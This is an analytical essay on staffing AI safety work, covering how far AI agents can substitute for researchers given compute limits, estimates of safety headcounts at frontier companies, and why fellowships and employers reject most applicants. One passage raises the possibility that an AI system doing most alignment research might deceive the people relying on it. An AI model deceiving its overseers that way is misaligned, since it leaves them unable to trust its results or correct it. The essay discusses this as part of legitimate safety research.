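Here F is research effort, K is compute for experiments, L is labour, γ is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising team will use σ per cent more compute per worker. At σ = 1 the function becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). At σ = 0.5 and γ = 0.5 it becomes 2LK/(L + K), the formula that could explain Google DeepMind's tenfold estimate.

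The table starts from a team with one unit each of labour and compute for experiments, weighted equally. It shows research effort relative to that starting point when agents multiply the labour but the compute stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Ten times the labour | A hundred times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Close to 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

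When σ is above one, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute, but when it is below one, adding labour can raise research effort only up to a limit. At σ = 0.5, research effort can never more than double, however many agents the team runs. At the same σ, if people mattered ten times as much as compute to a team, the two would matter equally once agents had multiplied the team's labour by ten.

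The top and bottom rows correspond to Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, the first from a model using raw compute and the second from one using near-frontier experiments. When they used only DeepMind's data, which had the most reliable wage figures, the estimates hardly changed, at 2.30 and −0.01. But when they calculated the price of compute differently, the higher estimate fell to 0.89. They describe this result as similar, although it is just below one, the value that separates good substitutes from poor ones.

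Their data are also a poor guide to agents. Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI did no research before 2025, so they measured how companies traded compute against human staff. To apply the model to automated research, they count each AI copy as a perfect replacement for a human researcher. On that assumption, a new hire could add very little to a team that runs many agents. OpenAI's agents were running for 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day by October, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian article on the November figures. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, a team of 40 would have the labour of 268 people. One more person would increase it by 0.4 per cent instead of 2.5 per cent, unless that person also brought more agents. But OpenAI counts an agent's day by running time, including time spent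 on tasks that fail.

In Whitfill and Wu's second model, a team that can learn what it needs from experiments a thousandth as large can run a thousand times as many. An alignment researcher who finds a small AI model with the same fault as a large one may therefore help a team short of chips more than a modest increase in its compute would.

More recent evidence, also about AI research in general, indicates that compute still matters. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, doubling the pace of progress would take 3.5 times as much labour. If compute grows in step, twice as much of each is enough. METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had been before October 2025, mostly because of AI. Tadepalli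 argues that Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to add compute as its researchers became more productive, and that if it did, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

METR saw no evidence that a lack of compute for experiments would significantly slow Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study. That finding could be right if Anthropic keeps buying enough compute to avoid a bottleneck. A safety team inside the company would benefit only if managers gave it a share of the new chips.

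OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 30 per cent of their team's compute and 40 per cent of its headcount. If those two losses would do equal damage, then under the formula with exponents, a given percentage change in headcount matters only 0.7 times as much as the same percentage change in compute. Google DeepMind's safety team had put this ratio at ten. The comparison is rough because the questions were hypothetical and the staff worked on all kinds of research. The smaller team they imagined would also still have its agents, which could do some of the missing colleagues' work.

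### Can compute replace judgement?

Leike expected AI to take over alignment research one type of task at a time, while people worked on the rest. He told Filan that very large gains would require automating 99 or 99.9 per cent of the tasks. If people do the remaining tasks at the same speed and spend no time on the automated ones, output per person rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s), where s is the automated share of the original work. Automating half the work doubles output, and automating 99 per cent multiplies it by 100. Until automation is nearly complete, the tasks that only people can do limit the pace of research.

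*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds a similar idea into a model in which research tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Technological progress lets the same compute do more research and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If that share barely falls, reducing the compute agents need soon stops helping much. The model leaves out compute for experiments, so it could overestimate the gains even if no task required people.

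Leike thought that AI could be very useful for automating alignment research even if it only did small, well-defined tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment after a paper. The system would not have to compete in the market, so a team could accept a slower one if it was easier to trust. He told Wiblin that judging work is easier than producing it in many fields, including alignment research, so a few people could direct a lot of AI labour.

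Leike also argued that automation would help alignment more than other AI research, because fewer people worked on alignment and both fields would benefit equally from the AI labour. That depends on how compute is divided. If 12 per cent of Anthropic's compute for AI-led research goes to safety, other research gets about seven times as much. Even allowing for Anthropic's conservative way of counting, alignment can't catch up with capability research through automation unless it uses compute much more efficiently or receives a larger share.

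*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that structural barriers are the main obstacle to useful automated alignment research, and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. It challenges the hope that alignment research will speed up as AI systems become more capable and more dangerous. Some forecasters have inferred from this hope that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. If the paper is right, a company that waits for a better model before preparing to use it for alignment will lose much of that period.

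Google DeepMind's experience with Gemini supports this objection, since a safeguard that an agent writes overnight still needs other teams' approval. More compute could help those teams test the safeguard, but it wouldn't settle how much extra delay for users a safer model is worth. Superalignment's experience also supports the objection, because its leaders believed they had uses for more compute but could not get the company to release it. However, an AI system that could test changes reliably and explain the results would remove some of these delays. It is therefore still unclear how far institutional barriers are separate from the limits of today's models.

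Researchers have to check the work of AI agents because the agents often fail, and this limits how far agents can make up for a shortage of people. At October's success rate of 46 per cent, an agent could reduce the time a researcher spends on a three-hour task to 2.1 hours on average, a saving of 29 per cent. This assumes that the researcher spends half an hour checking the agent's work and does the task from scratch if the agent failed. At March's success rate of 23 per cent, the saving would have been only 6 per cent. If checking takes an hour and a half, using the agent takes longer than doing the task without it, even at the October rate.

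Some alignment research is quick to check, such as testing whether a probe detects attempts at cybercrime. It is much harder to check an argument that a model will stay honest when it is more capable than its overseers, because current experiments may not be able to settle the question. Leike also raised the possibility that a system doing most of the alignment research might deceive the people relying on it. A team could use other AI systems to look for deception, but someone would have to decide when to believe those systems.

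OpenAI's reports suggest that people still supplied most of the judgement in the autumn of 2026. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that they struggled with research judgement and planning experiments. Work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct. In the six months covered by the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Safety researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind the company's newest models, while some researchers working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, said they had developed ideas with an agent.

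OpenAI also put more people onto safety as its agents improved. Between January and September, the staff time it recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent, through both hiring and transfers from other research. The July incident explains part of the increase, so it is not a clean test of whether agents make people more valuable. Still, even a company with plenty of agents wanted much more human work on safety. This demand may not last. One of OpenAI's pre-training researchers thought they were still better than the agents at telling which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure that this would remain true for long.

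## Are company safety teams small for want of candidates or of approved posts?

Imagine two AI companies with 100 safety staff each. Company A has approved 100 posts, filled them all and turned away 40 applicants it would have liked to hire. Company B has approved 150 posts and has failed for a year to fill 50 of them. One more strong applicant would enlarge only Company B's team, to 101. Company A could hire her only in place of someone else, although the person she displaced might do useful work elsewhere.

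More training places would help Company B grow, whereas Company A will grow only if its managers approve more posts. Real companies rarely disclose how many safety posts they have approved or how many are vacant, so outsiders have to rely on estimates of staff numbers, job advertisements and what insiders say.

### How many people work on safety?

*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg column that Mint republished, estimates how many people work on safety at four AI companies. The companies declined to supply figures, so Olson asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to produce some. Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, or about 3.4 per cent of the companies' combined workforce of more than 11,000. Anthropic had 119 of the 373.

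Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources. Its broad definition of safety covered security and protecting users' mental health as well as aligning models with human values. It also included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff" who might work on safety, fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws. Some of these people may not be employees, which would make the true share of staff lower. But a search of public profiles misses anyone who doesn't describe their work online, and Olson accepted that Glass.ai had probably missed some relevant staff.

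OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic objected that the estimates were too low, and again declined to give their own. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams and that the figure of 119 "materially understates" how many of its people work on reducing risks from advanced AI. OpenAI said its safety teams were large and growing, and Google DeepMind said it had an extensive team across the company. xAI did not reply. The objection is reasonable, since an engineer who builds safeguards into a product may not have "safety" in her job title. But even if Glass.ai had missed half the people working on safety, the share would be below 7 per cent.

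A narrower definition gives much smaller numbers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents in September 2025, with 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. At the companies, McAleese tried to count only teams working full time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of how models work inside, and found 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Together they made up one in seven of the technical researchers he counted, while the UK's AI Security Institute alone had 50.

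Glass.ai's figure for Anthropic is three times McAleese's. Anthropic hired people in the six months between the two estimates, but their different definitions probably explain most of the gap. For example, Andrea Vallone led OpenAI's research on how models should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependency or mental illness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. That work fits Glass.ai's definition but might not fit McAleese's. Her move to Anthropic in January 2026 gave the company another safety researcher but did not add anyone to the field.

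McAleese had made a similar estimate in 2022, so his figures also give some idea of growth.

| Type of work | 2022 | 2025 | Yearly growth between the two estimates | Yearly growth in McAleese's fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 26% | 21% |
| Non-technical | 100 | 500 | 71% | About 30% |

Some of the growth between the two estimates comes from a longer list of organisations. The fitted growth rates have a different weakness, because McAleese gave each organisation its 2025 headcount for every year since it was founded. His model therefore has 40 safety researchers at Anthropic in 2021, the year the company began, and no growth afterwards. The rates reflect how quickly people founded new organisations and don't measure growth in the companies' teams.

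Readers of McAleese's analysis found both undercounts and overcounts. One, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, estimated that it had 18 technical staff, not the 10 McAleese listed, and added that many academics do safety research outside organisations labelled as AI safety. Another, from a Cambridge centre listed with 25 people, thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. The totals are accurate enough to show that the field is small, but they don't show whether any one employer is struggling to recruit.

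### Evidence that companies limit posts

MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for new safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It reported that most organisations could not take on more juniors because they had too few senior people to supervise them. Some larger, well-established organisations clearly had the capacity to grow, but internal rules on allocating headcount stopped them.

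The MATS Research interviews are the most direct evidence for a limit on approved posts, because people involved in hiring described teams that could have absorbed more staff. MATS Research did not name the organisations or say how many there were. It interviewed government bodies as well as companies, so some of them may not have been AI companies.

In December 2025, Shah told Wiblin that Google DeepMind was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI, though it had some open roles. That makes a lack of approved posts a more likely explanation for his team's small hiring round in February, which drew many applicants. But the team may also have been more selective than its rivals, and Shah's remark isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

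Shah also pointed out that Google DeepMind was paying for an AGI safety team it did not need to have, which he meant as evidence that the company cares about safety. Because the team is optional, its size depends on how much the company's managers are willing to spend, whereas a company has to employ enough engineers to keep its products running.

A lack of money can't be the reason for a small safety team at Anthropic. The company had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the document it filed before selling shares to the public. A hundred more safety researchers at $1 million a year each would cost less than a thousandth of that annually. Anthropic was also willing to hire in general. Its workforce grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes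 UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. That is an average net gain of more than 200 people a month, which exceeds the 119 safety workers Glass.ai could find there. If managers wanted a much larger safety team and did not have one, the most likely obstacles were a lack of suitable people or of anyone to supervise them.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that management decisions can matter more than the supply of outside candidates. Part of that year's rise in staff time on safety came from researchers who transferred from other work. Their own choice or the company's had kept them off safety until then, not a shortage of applicants.

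Transfers also complicate the comparison between Company A and Company B. MATS Research found that AI companies rely heavily on their own engineers to fill jobs building safety measures into products, because those engineers already know the company's systems. If an outsider gets such a job instead of an engineer from a product team, the safety team ends up the same size as it would have with the transfer, and the product team has one more engineer.

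### Evidence that posts are hard to fill

Google DeepMind's safety team was recruiting again in July 2026, so its managers had not frozen posts permanently. But this doesn't prove that earlier rounds left posts unfilled, because a team that fills every post will advertise again as soon as it gets permission to grow.

A company advertising safety posts may also be replacing people who have left. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported a former researcher's claim that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024. A team of 30 that loses 15 has to recruit 15 to return to its old size, so it can advertise for months without growing. Anthropic has lost senior people too. Olson mentions Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research Team and resigned in February 2026, writing of constant pressure to set aside what matters most. When people leave for such reasons,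 a company can have approved posts and good applicants and still have a small team.

Job advertisements give a rough idea of what companies want. Jean-Stanislas Denain and Campbell Hutcheson analysed them in early March 2026 for Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. Their report, *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (2026), found that research made up 12 per cent of open roles at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI, while sales and related work made up 31 and 28 per cent. OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development were 3 per cent of its total, which implies about 700 openings, about 50 of them in research. Only some of those 50 can have been for safety researchers. The number of hires could still be larger because, as Denain and Hutcheson warn, one advertisement may lead to one hire, ten or none.

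Safety jobs outside research add to the total. *What frontier AI labs are actually building*, a website that sorts job advertisements into categories, listed 58 trust-and-safety openings at OpenAI in May 2026, about 9 per cent of the company's openings. That is well above the 3.4 per cent of staff that Glass.ai found across the four companies. The two categories differ, and the website is a weak source, but a gap that large could reflect either fast expansion or trouble filling posts.

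To tell whether a company is short of candidates or of approved posts, one would need to know how long its advertisements stay up, because the number of openings on a single day can be the same in both cases. That number equals the openings that appear each month multiplied by the months each one lasts. If OpenAI fills a trust-and-safety post in two months, 58 openings mean that 29 new ones appear every month, or about 350 a year, and the company has no trouble finding people. If each post takes a year to fill, the same 58 openings mean that fewer than five appear each month, and candidates are scarce.

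Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* reports that Anthropic told investors competition for qualified employees was exceptionally intense. The company had more than 600 open roles in November 2026, about one for every nine employees. The warning covers every kind of employee, and companies preparing to sell shares have good legal reasons to list any possible risk. Even so, this evidence makes a general freeze on posts very unlikely.

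Anthropic also narrows its choice of candidates. According to an Axios report repeated by Free Press Journal, Anthropic's interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. An excellent engineer who honestly says they would be unhappy may not get the job.

Some safety researchers would not want to work at Anthropic. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, but *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes prominent members of that community who now see the company as a threat. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to cause a catastrophe that kills everyone. Nobody has measured how many potential applicants share this view. If many of the most experienced ones do, Anthropic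 could have thousands of applicants and still be short of the people it most wants.

### What the size of a team can show

A small team has few openings for outsiders, whatever the reason for its size. If a team of 40 grows by 25 per cent in a year and loses 10 per cent of its staff, it needs only 14 recruits that year, so a few dozen good candidates are enough to make competition severe.

A team's share of the workforce is a poor guide to how fast it is hiring. Anthropic's workforce became 5.6 times as large in 21 months. A safety team there that doubled in that time would have grown by nearly 50 per cent a year, much faster than McAleese's estimates for technical safety work, yet its share of the company's staff would have fallen by almost two thirds. Glass.ai's estimate of 3.4 per cent is better evidence about priorities. It shows that the four companies assigned most of their staff to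 other work, which they could have done whether safety candidates were scarce or plentiful.

In 2025, the number of approved posts seems to have limited Google DeepMind's safety teams more than the number of candidates did, at least for the kinds of researcher who applied in large numbers. Anthropic is harder to judge, but a shortage of people who met its standards is more plausible there because it had the money and was approving thousands of posts.

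The two limits can also affect each other. A manager who expects to find only five good people may ask for only five posts, and the team will then look full even though a lack of candidates keeps it small. If an outstanding sixth person applies, the manager may be able to get another post approved for her. But someone who only just meets the standard is more likely to take a place that another applicant would have filled equally well.

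## Why do organisations that need people reject most applicants?

Many AI safety fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. Even so, these programmes were on course to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, about twice as many as McAleese counted working full time in the field in September 2025, and employers still reported shortages.

MATS, the fellowship that MATS Research runs, accepted a third of applicants in summer 2022 but only 4.3 per cent in summer 2025. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for summer 2026. Of these, 1,991 passed an AI screen and 804 reached the stage of applying to particular mentors. The mentors ranked 189, and MATS made 126 offers, which is 5.7 per cent of applicants.

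If a person applies to several programmes, their chance of at least one offer is higher than the acceptance rate of any one programme. Someone with an independent 3 per cent chance at each of five fellowships has a 14 per cent chance of at least one offer. In practice the chances are not independent, because the programmes select for similar things.

Fellows then have to find jobs. About 80 per cent of the people who completed MATS before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. If the same share of the 2026 fellows did so, they would need 1,600 to 2,000 jobs, more than McAleese counted in the entire field. Some people complete more than one fellowship, which would reduce that number, and MATS probably places its fellows better than most programmes do. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which analyses data on more than 600 former fellows, does not show how many still work in the field one, two or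 three years later.

### An old complaint

*After one year of applying for EA jobs*, a 2019 account that many effective altruists read, describes a pseudonymous applicant's year of failed applications. The applicant had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and published eight peer-reviewed papers while studying. Twenty applications, mostly for jobs in research, grant-making and movement-building, took seven to eight weeks of full-time work and produced no offer. The applicant spent 50 hours applying to one research programme, which rejected them after a second work test. Another person replied that seven applications in 2018 had taken about 100 hours and led to three offers, all for temporary placements. Few of these jobs were in AI safety, so the two accounts mainly show that by 2019 people were already hearing that they were needed and then failing to find work.

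The argument resumed in February 2026, when Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, asked why organisations with plenty of money and hundreds of outstanding applicants did not create more jobs. Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, said that applicants with excellent credentials often lack the skills or knowledge of the field that a job requires, and that organisations may not have enough managers to absorb more staff.

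Nick was not satisfied. He answered that any employer with 300 good applicants will choose whoever needs the least training, which is what happens when workers are plentiful. When demand for technology jumped during the pandemic, companies hired people who did not quite fit and trained them. He asked why, if managers are the bottleneck, funders don't pay for more middle managers and better training. Another commenter pointed out that large companies can take more risks with each hire, whereas one bad choice in an organisation of ten is a tenth of the staff.

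Ebenezer Dukakis compared the recruiting campaign to a restaurant that advertises its tacos all over the city and runs out after 50 customers. The tacos may be as good as advertised, but people who drove across town for nothing are unlikely to come back. His objection holds even if Barnes is entirely right. The world may need many more people working on AI safety than existing organisations can employ, and someone about to leave a career needs to know about both the need and the limited number of jobs.

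### Too few people to supervise

The best evidence for Barnes's point about managers comes from 23 interviews that MATS Research held in the last quarter of 2025. John Teichman conducted and analysed them all himself. MATS Research chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, mainly for their technical work, and he interviewed fewer people about governance. He reported his impressions, not how many people gave each answer.

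The interviewees said that organisations look for recruits who can choose their own research direction and be useful almost immediately, because senior people can guide only a few juniors well. A bad hire would waste scarce supervision, so organisations rely most on having worked with a candidate, or on a recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they know. Interviewees complained that every professor calls their students brilliant, so ordinary academic references help little.

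AI agents may make juniors even less attractive to hire. Experienced engineers could recognise and correct badly designed code from an agent, while juniors often accepted it. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. A senior researcher with a few spare hours a week may get more done by directing agents than by training a graduate, although the graduate might eventually train others.

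BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports much the same from more than ten hiring managers, who wanted people who could lead work independently from the start. Both organisations have an interest in the answers, because BlueDot recommends its own free course to readers and MATS Research was asking for donations to train more people. But the finding about supervision goes against MATS Research's interest, since it implies that many of the juniors it trains will struggle to find jobs.

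Many researchers have offered to supervise fellows through MATS. For its winter 2024–25 programme, 87 would-be mentors applied and asked for a total of 223 fellows, when MATS expected to accept about 80. By winter 2026 it was accepting only 27 per cent of the mentors who applied. This suggests that some researchers could supervise a junior but don't because nobody has funded the position. It doesn't contradict the interviews outright, because mentoring a fellow for three months is a much smaller commitment than employing one, and MATS selects mentors partly on expert opinion of their research directions.

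### How fast supervision can grow

Suppose each senior researcher guides k juniors, training takes T years, and a share p of the juniors become senior. Then S seniors guide kS juniors, of whom about kS/T finish each year and about pkS/T become senior. The number of seniors therefore grows by a fraction of about pk/T a year, which is 25 per cent if k = 2, p = 0.5 and T = 4.

On these assumptions, a field with 100 seniors would have 200 juniors. Each year 50 juniors would finish their training, which would free 50 places, and the 25 who became senior would have room for another 50 juniors, so the field could take about 100 newcomers. If 2,000 people applied, it would have to reject 95 per cent of them even if they were all excellent.

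The formula is somewhat optimistic because it assumes that a quarter of juniors finish every year, whereas in a growing field most juniors have started recently. If each junior needs the full four years, S seniors become S × (1 + pk) in that time. The number of seniors then doubles in four years, or grows by 19 per cent a year.

| Juniors per senior (k) | Share who become senior (p) | Years of training (T) | Yearly growth, simple formula | Yearly growth if everyone needs the full time |
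|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 25% | 19% |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 4 | 15% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 4 | 38% | 26% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 4 | 40% | 27% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 41% |

The figure of 1.2 juniors per senior comes from MATS, which planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026. Most mentors also have their own research to do. Some supervisors take on far more people, such as the Google DeepMind staff who supervised about five outside researchers each.

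Nick's suggestion of paying for managers and training makes sense in this model, because good training could raise k and p or shorten T. If a tenth of seniors leave each year, growth in the first row falls from 25 to 15 per cent. Experienced people from outside add supervisors without a four-year wait, provided they can supervise the work. Ten a year joining a field of 100 seniors would initially add as much to its growth as raising k from 2 to 2.8. An organisation that turns such a person away loses her own work and the places she would have created for juniors.

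### Suitable people whom employers miss

Several fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, and a shortage of supervisors can't explain that. Either few applicants are suitable or the programmes fail to recognise some who are.

Suitable applicants are hard to identify when they are rare. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 applicants are suitable, and that a test passes 80 per cent of those 30 and 10 per cent of the rest. It passes 24 suitable people and 97 unsuitable ones, so only 24 of the 121 who pass could do the job. It also rejects six suitable people. The table shows the effect of adding more tests of the same accuracy, if their errors are independent.

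| Tests passed | Suitable people left | Unsuitable people left | Share who are suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 970 | 3% |
| 1 | 24 | 97 | 20% |
| 2 | 19 | 10 | 66% |
| 3 | 15 | 1 | 94% |

After three tests, almost no unsuitable candidates remain, but half of the suitable ones have been rejected too. The number of tests worth using depends on how the harm done by a bad hire compares with the good done by a suitable one. If the two are equal, hiring is worthwhile once a candidate is more than 50 per cent likely to be suitable, which takes two tests. If the harm is five times as great, the threshold is 83 per cent, which takes three. Small organisations with few supervisors have reason to fear bad hires, although leaving a post empty for eight months also does harm.

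This arithmetic also explains why employers like references. Suppose trusted colleagues recommend 100 people, of whom 30 are suitable. After a single test, 24 of the 31 who pass are suitable. That is 77 per cent, a higher share than two tests achieve with the open pool. But relying on references excludes suitable people whom nobody in the field knows.

Selection data from MATS (2026) show that real tests make many mistakes. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares MATS applications with the ratings mentors later gave fellows. In three successive cohorts, the applications explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in ratings. Each comparison used fewer than 70 fellows, so some of this apparent success is probably due to chance. But only people who got in received ratings, and a test usually looks weaker among people who have already done well on it. The same problem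 affects the finding that coding test scores helped predict who got in but had no relation to mentors' ratings. The analysis recommended giving the coding test less weight or dropping it.

MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* examines the scores an AI model gave applicants in summer 2026. In the largest track, there was an 82 per cent chance that an applicant ranked by a mentor had a higher score than one no mentor ranked, compared with 50 per cent if the scores were random. Among finalists, the figure fell to 68 per cent. For 87 applicants, the scores had almost no relation to their results on a work test that Anthropic designed. MATS can therefore identify many of the weakest applications, but choosing between good ones involves a lot of guesswork.

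Fourteen people who had trained with Neel Nanda also failed the scoring, but mentors still ranked eight of them, mostly through Nanda's separate selection process. Nanda may have valued different qualities or preferred people he had trained. Still, in this small example, some people whom a general process had turned down did well with someone who knew their work.

AI tools make the problem worse. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* describes a test in which applicants judged a hypothetical research project. Mentors ranked 47 per cent of the people whose answers exceeded expectations and 12 per cent of those whose answers fell below them. MATS flagged another 24 applicants for misusing AI, and their average score matched that of the best group. Mentors ranked only three of these applicants, so the mentors seem to have looked beyond the score. An employer who doesn't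 notice the cheating could easily choose the wrong people.

### Experienced people at the door

Eighteen professionals gave interviews in 2026 about their attempts to enter AI safety. They had worked for 15 years on average, in fields such as technology, law, government and health care. One applicant for a job managing a small team went through eight stages in eight months, including two work tests that took eight hours in total, several interviews and a work trial. Another found that the final interviewer did not know what the candidate had submitted earlier. Seven no longer felt able to continue, and five had put their energy into their own projects.

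Seven leaders and recruiters described hiring from the employer's perspective. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. Reading them at five minutes each would take 56 hours, and by one account some reviewers spent only 30 seconds on a CV. One employer regularly found at least 20 people per round who looked ready to advance. Another said that candidates with impressive CVs in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled.

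Recruiters also said they asked about event attendance, participation in known programmes and familiarity with the field's vocabulary. These questions are meant to find people who care about the problem, but they favour people who have spent time in the community. A lawyer who has worried about AI for years may not know the vocabulary, and an ambitious graduate can learn it without caring much about the problem.

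*Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles* argues that the least obvious reason for early rejection is a lack of what it calls "context". People disagree about how long context takes to acquire. One AI safety organisation hired a senior professional with no experience of the field to deal with outside institutions, and within weeks the new hire knew enough to make a large difference. Some managers doubt that this would work for posts closer to research. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* also says that the field is short of people, yet many mid-career professionals have struggled to enter it.

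The 18 professionals are not a representative sample. Most came forward after reading an earlier article about the same difficulties, so people with bad experiences were more likely to take part. The interviewers also did not separately analyse those who had found jobs. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) gives another account of these difficulties, from a freelance web developer trying to enter the field. Some of the frustration has little to do with AI safety. Fortune (2026) reported that four in five job-seekers in a LinkedIn survey felt unprepared to find work that year.

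Still, the critics have a better case about experienced people than about graduates. An employer has a good reason to reject someone who needs years of guidance if no supervisor has time to give it. That reason is much weaker for a manager who needs a few weeks to learn about the field and could then take work off senior colleagues. Long experience elsewhere doesn't prove that she can do the job, as the disappointing work trials show. But an employer that rejects her for not attending the right events, before testing her work, doesn't find out whether she can do it.

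### Better ways to choose

Some employers Teichman interviewed wanted four-week work trials. They thought these would let them assess four to five times as many people as longer placements, though less research would get done. Others wanted longer trials, because even three months often failed to show whether someone could do research without close supervision. Short trials may still be enough to judge an engineer's code or an organiser's planning. Every trial also takes some of a senior person's time, and candidates with jobs, children or visa problems may be unable to take part.

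Another proposal is for mentors to write structured evaluations of each fellow's research judgement, speed, communication and independence, which employers could compare. The separate headings might add little, because mentors who think highly of a fellow tend to give high marks for everything. In MATS's data, a single overall impression accounts for 60 to 70 per cent of the variation in mentors' ratings. Even one overall mark would be useful if employers knew how strict each mentor was.

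Where a referee works seems to matter less than employers might expect. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that fellows with a referee from an AI safety organisation received ratings about a third of a point higher on a ten-point scale. Once MATS accounted for its reviewers' scores, referee type did not improve predictions of these ratings. MATS looked only at where referees worked, not at what they wrote, so a detailed reference from someone who has supervised the candidate could still tell an employer a lot.

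Programmes could also share what they learn about applicants. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) includes one person's log of 22 hours spent on an unsuccessful application to MATS, four of them on the general form. If all 2,203 applicants for the following summer spent just four hours each, the total was about 8,800 hours, or nearly five years of full-time work for one person. That summer, mentors ranked 63 people for whom MATS had no immediate place. With their permission, other programmes could have interviewed them straight away.

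One of the experienced professionals suggested going further and copying a former US government fellowship, in which every federal agency accepted the results of a single assessment. A common test would spare applicants many repeated assessments, but an error in someone's result would affect all their applications. If five employers each use an independent test that passes 80 per cent of suitable people, almost every suitable applicant passes at least one. If all five rely on the same test, a fifth of suitable applicants fail everywhere. Programmes could avoid much of this by letting applicants with a good result skip early stages, without rejecting anyone for a bad one.

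Critics in the February dispute also proposed limiting the number of applications, perhaps to the first 70. They argued that the best of a much smaller group would not be noticeably worse. If ability follows a normal distribution, the best of 1,000 applicants is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is 2.5 above it. If the selection process explains a quarter of the variation in ability, the person ranked highest is on average 1.6 standard deviations above the mean with 1,000 applicants and 1.25 with 100. Ten times as many applications therefore raise the average ability of the top-ranked applicant by about a third of a standard deviation. That could matter a lot for a post in which exceptional people achieve many times what others do, but for many jobs it hardly justifies the extra hours. Choosing 70 applications at random would be fairer than accepting the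 first 70, which would favour people who hear about jobs early and who often have friends in the field.

MATS doubts that changing its selection process alone would produce dramatic improvements. Mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of ten over four successive cohorts, even though MATS moved part of the review to a central team for the last one. Mentors may have raised their standards as fellows improved, which would hide some progress. But if the number of places stays the same, better selection mostly changes who gets them. To accept many more people, organisations would need more supervisors, or recruits who need less supervision.

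## Which kinds of people are hardest to find?

A kind of worker can be hard to find because few such people exist, or because employers want more of them than apply. In AI safety, often only one of these is true. Hardly anyone can start a line of research that others will spend years on, but in 2024 very few organisations had a job for such a person. Some organisations hiring people to run training programmes in 2026 had the opposite problem. Plenty of people can do that sort of job, and hundreds applied, but the organisations considered almost none of them suitable.

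### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS interviewed 31 senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts about the people they needed. Kidd used their answers to describe three profiles in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024).

Connectors turn theoretical arguments about AI risk into new lines of experimental research. One example is Buck Shlegeris, known for his work on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they might be working against their users. Iterators, such as Neel Nanda, work within an existing line of research, running experiments quickly and using each result to decide what to try next. Amplifiers understand the research well enough to contribute to it, but they are most useful managing people and projects so that others get more done.

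What the interviewees wanted depended on where they worked.

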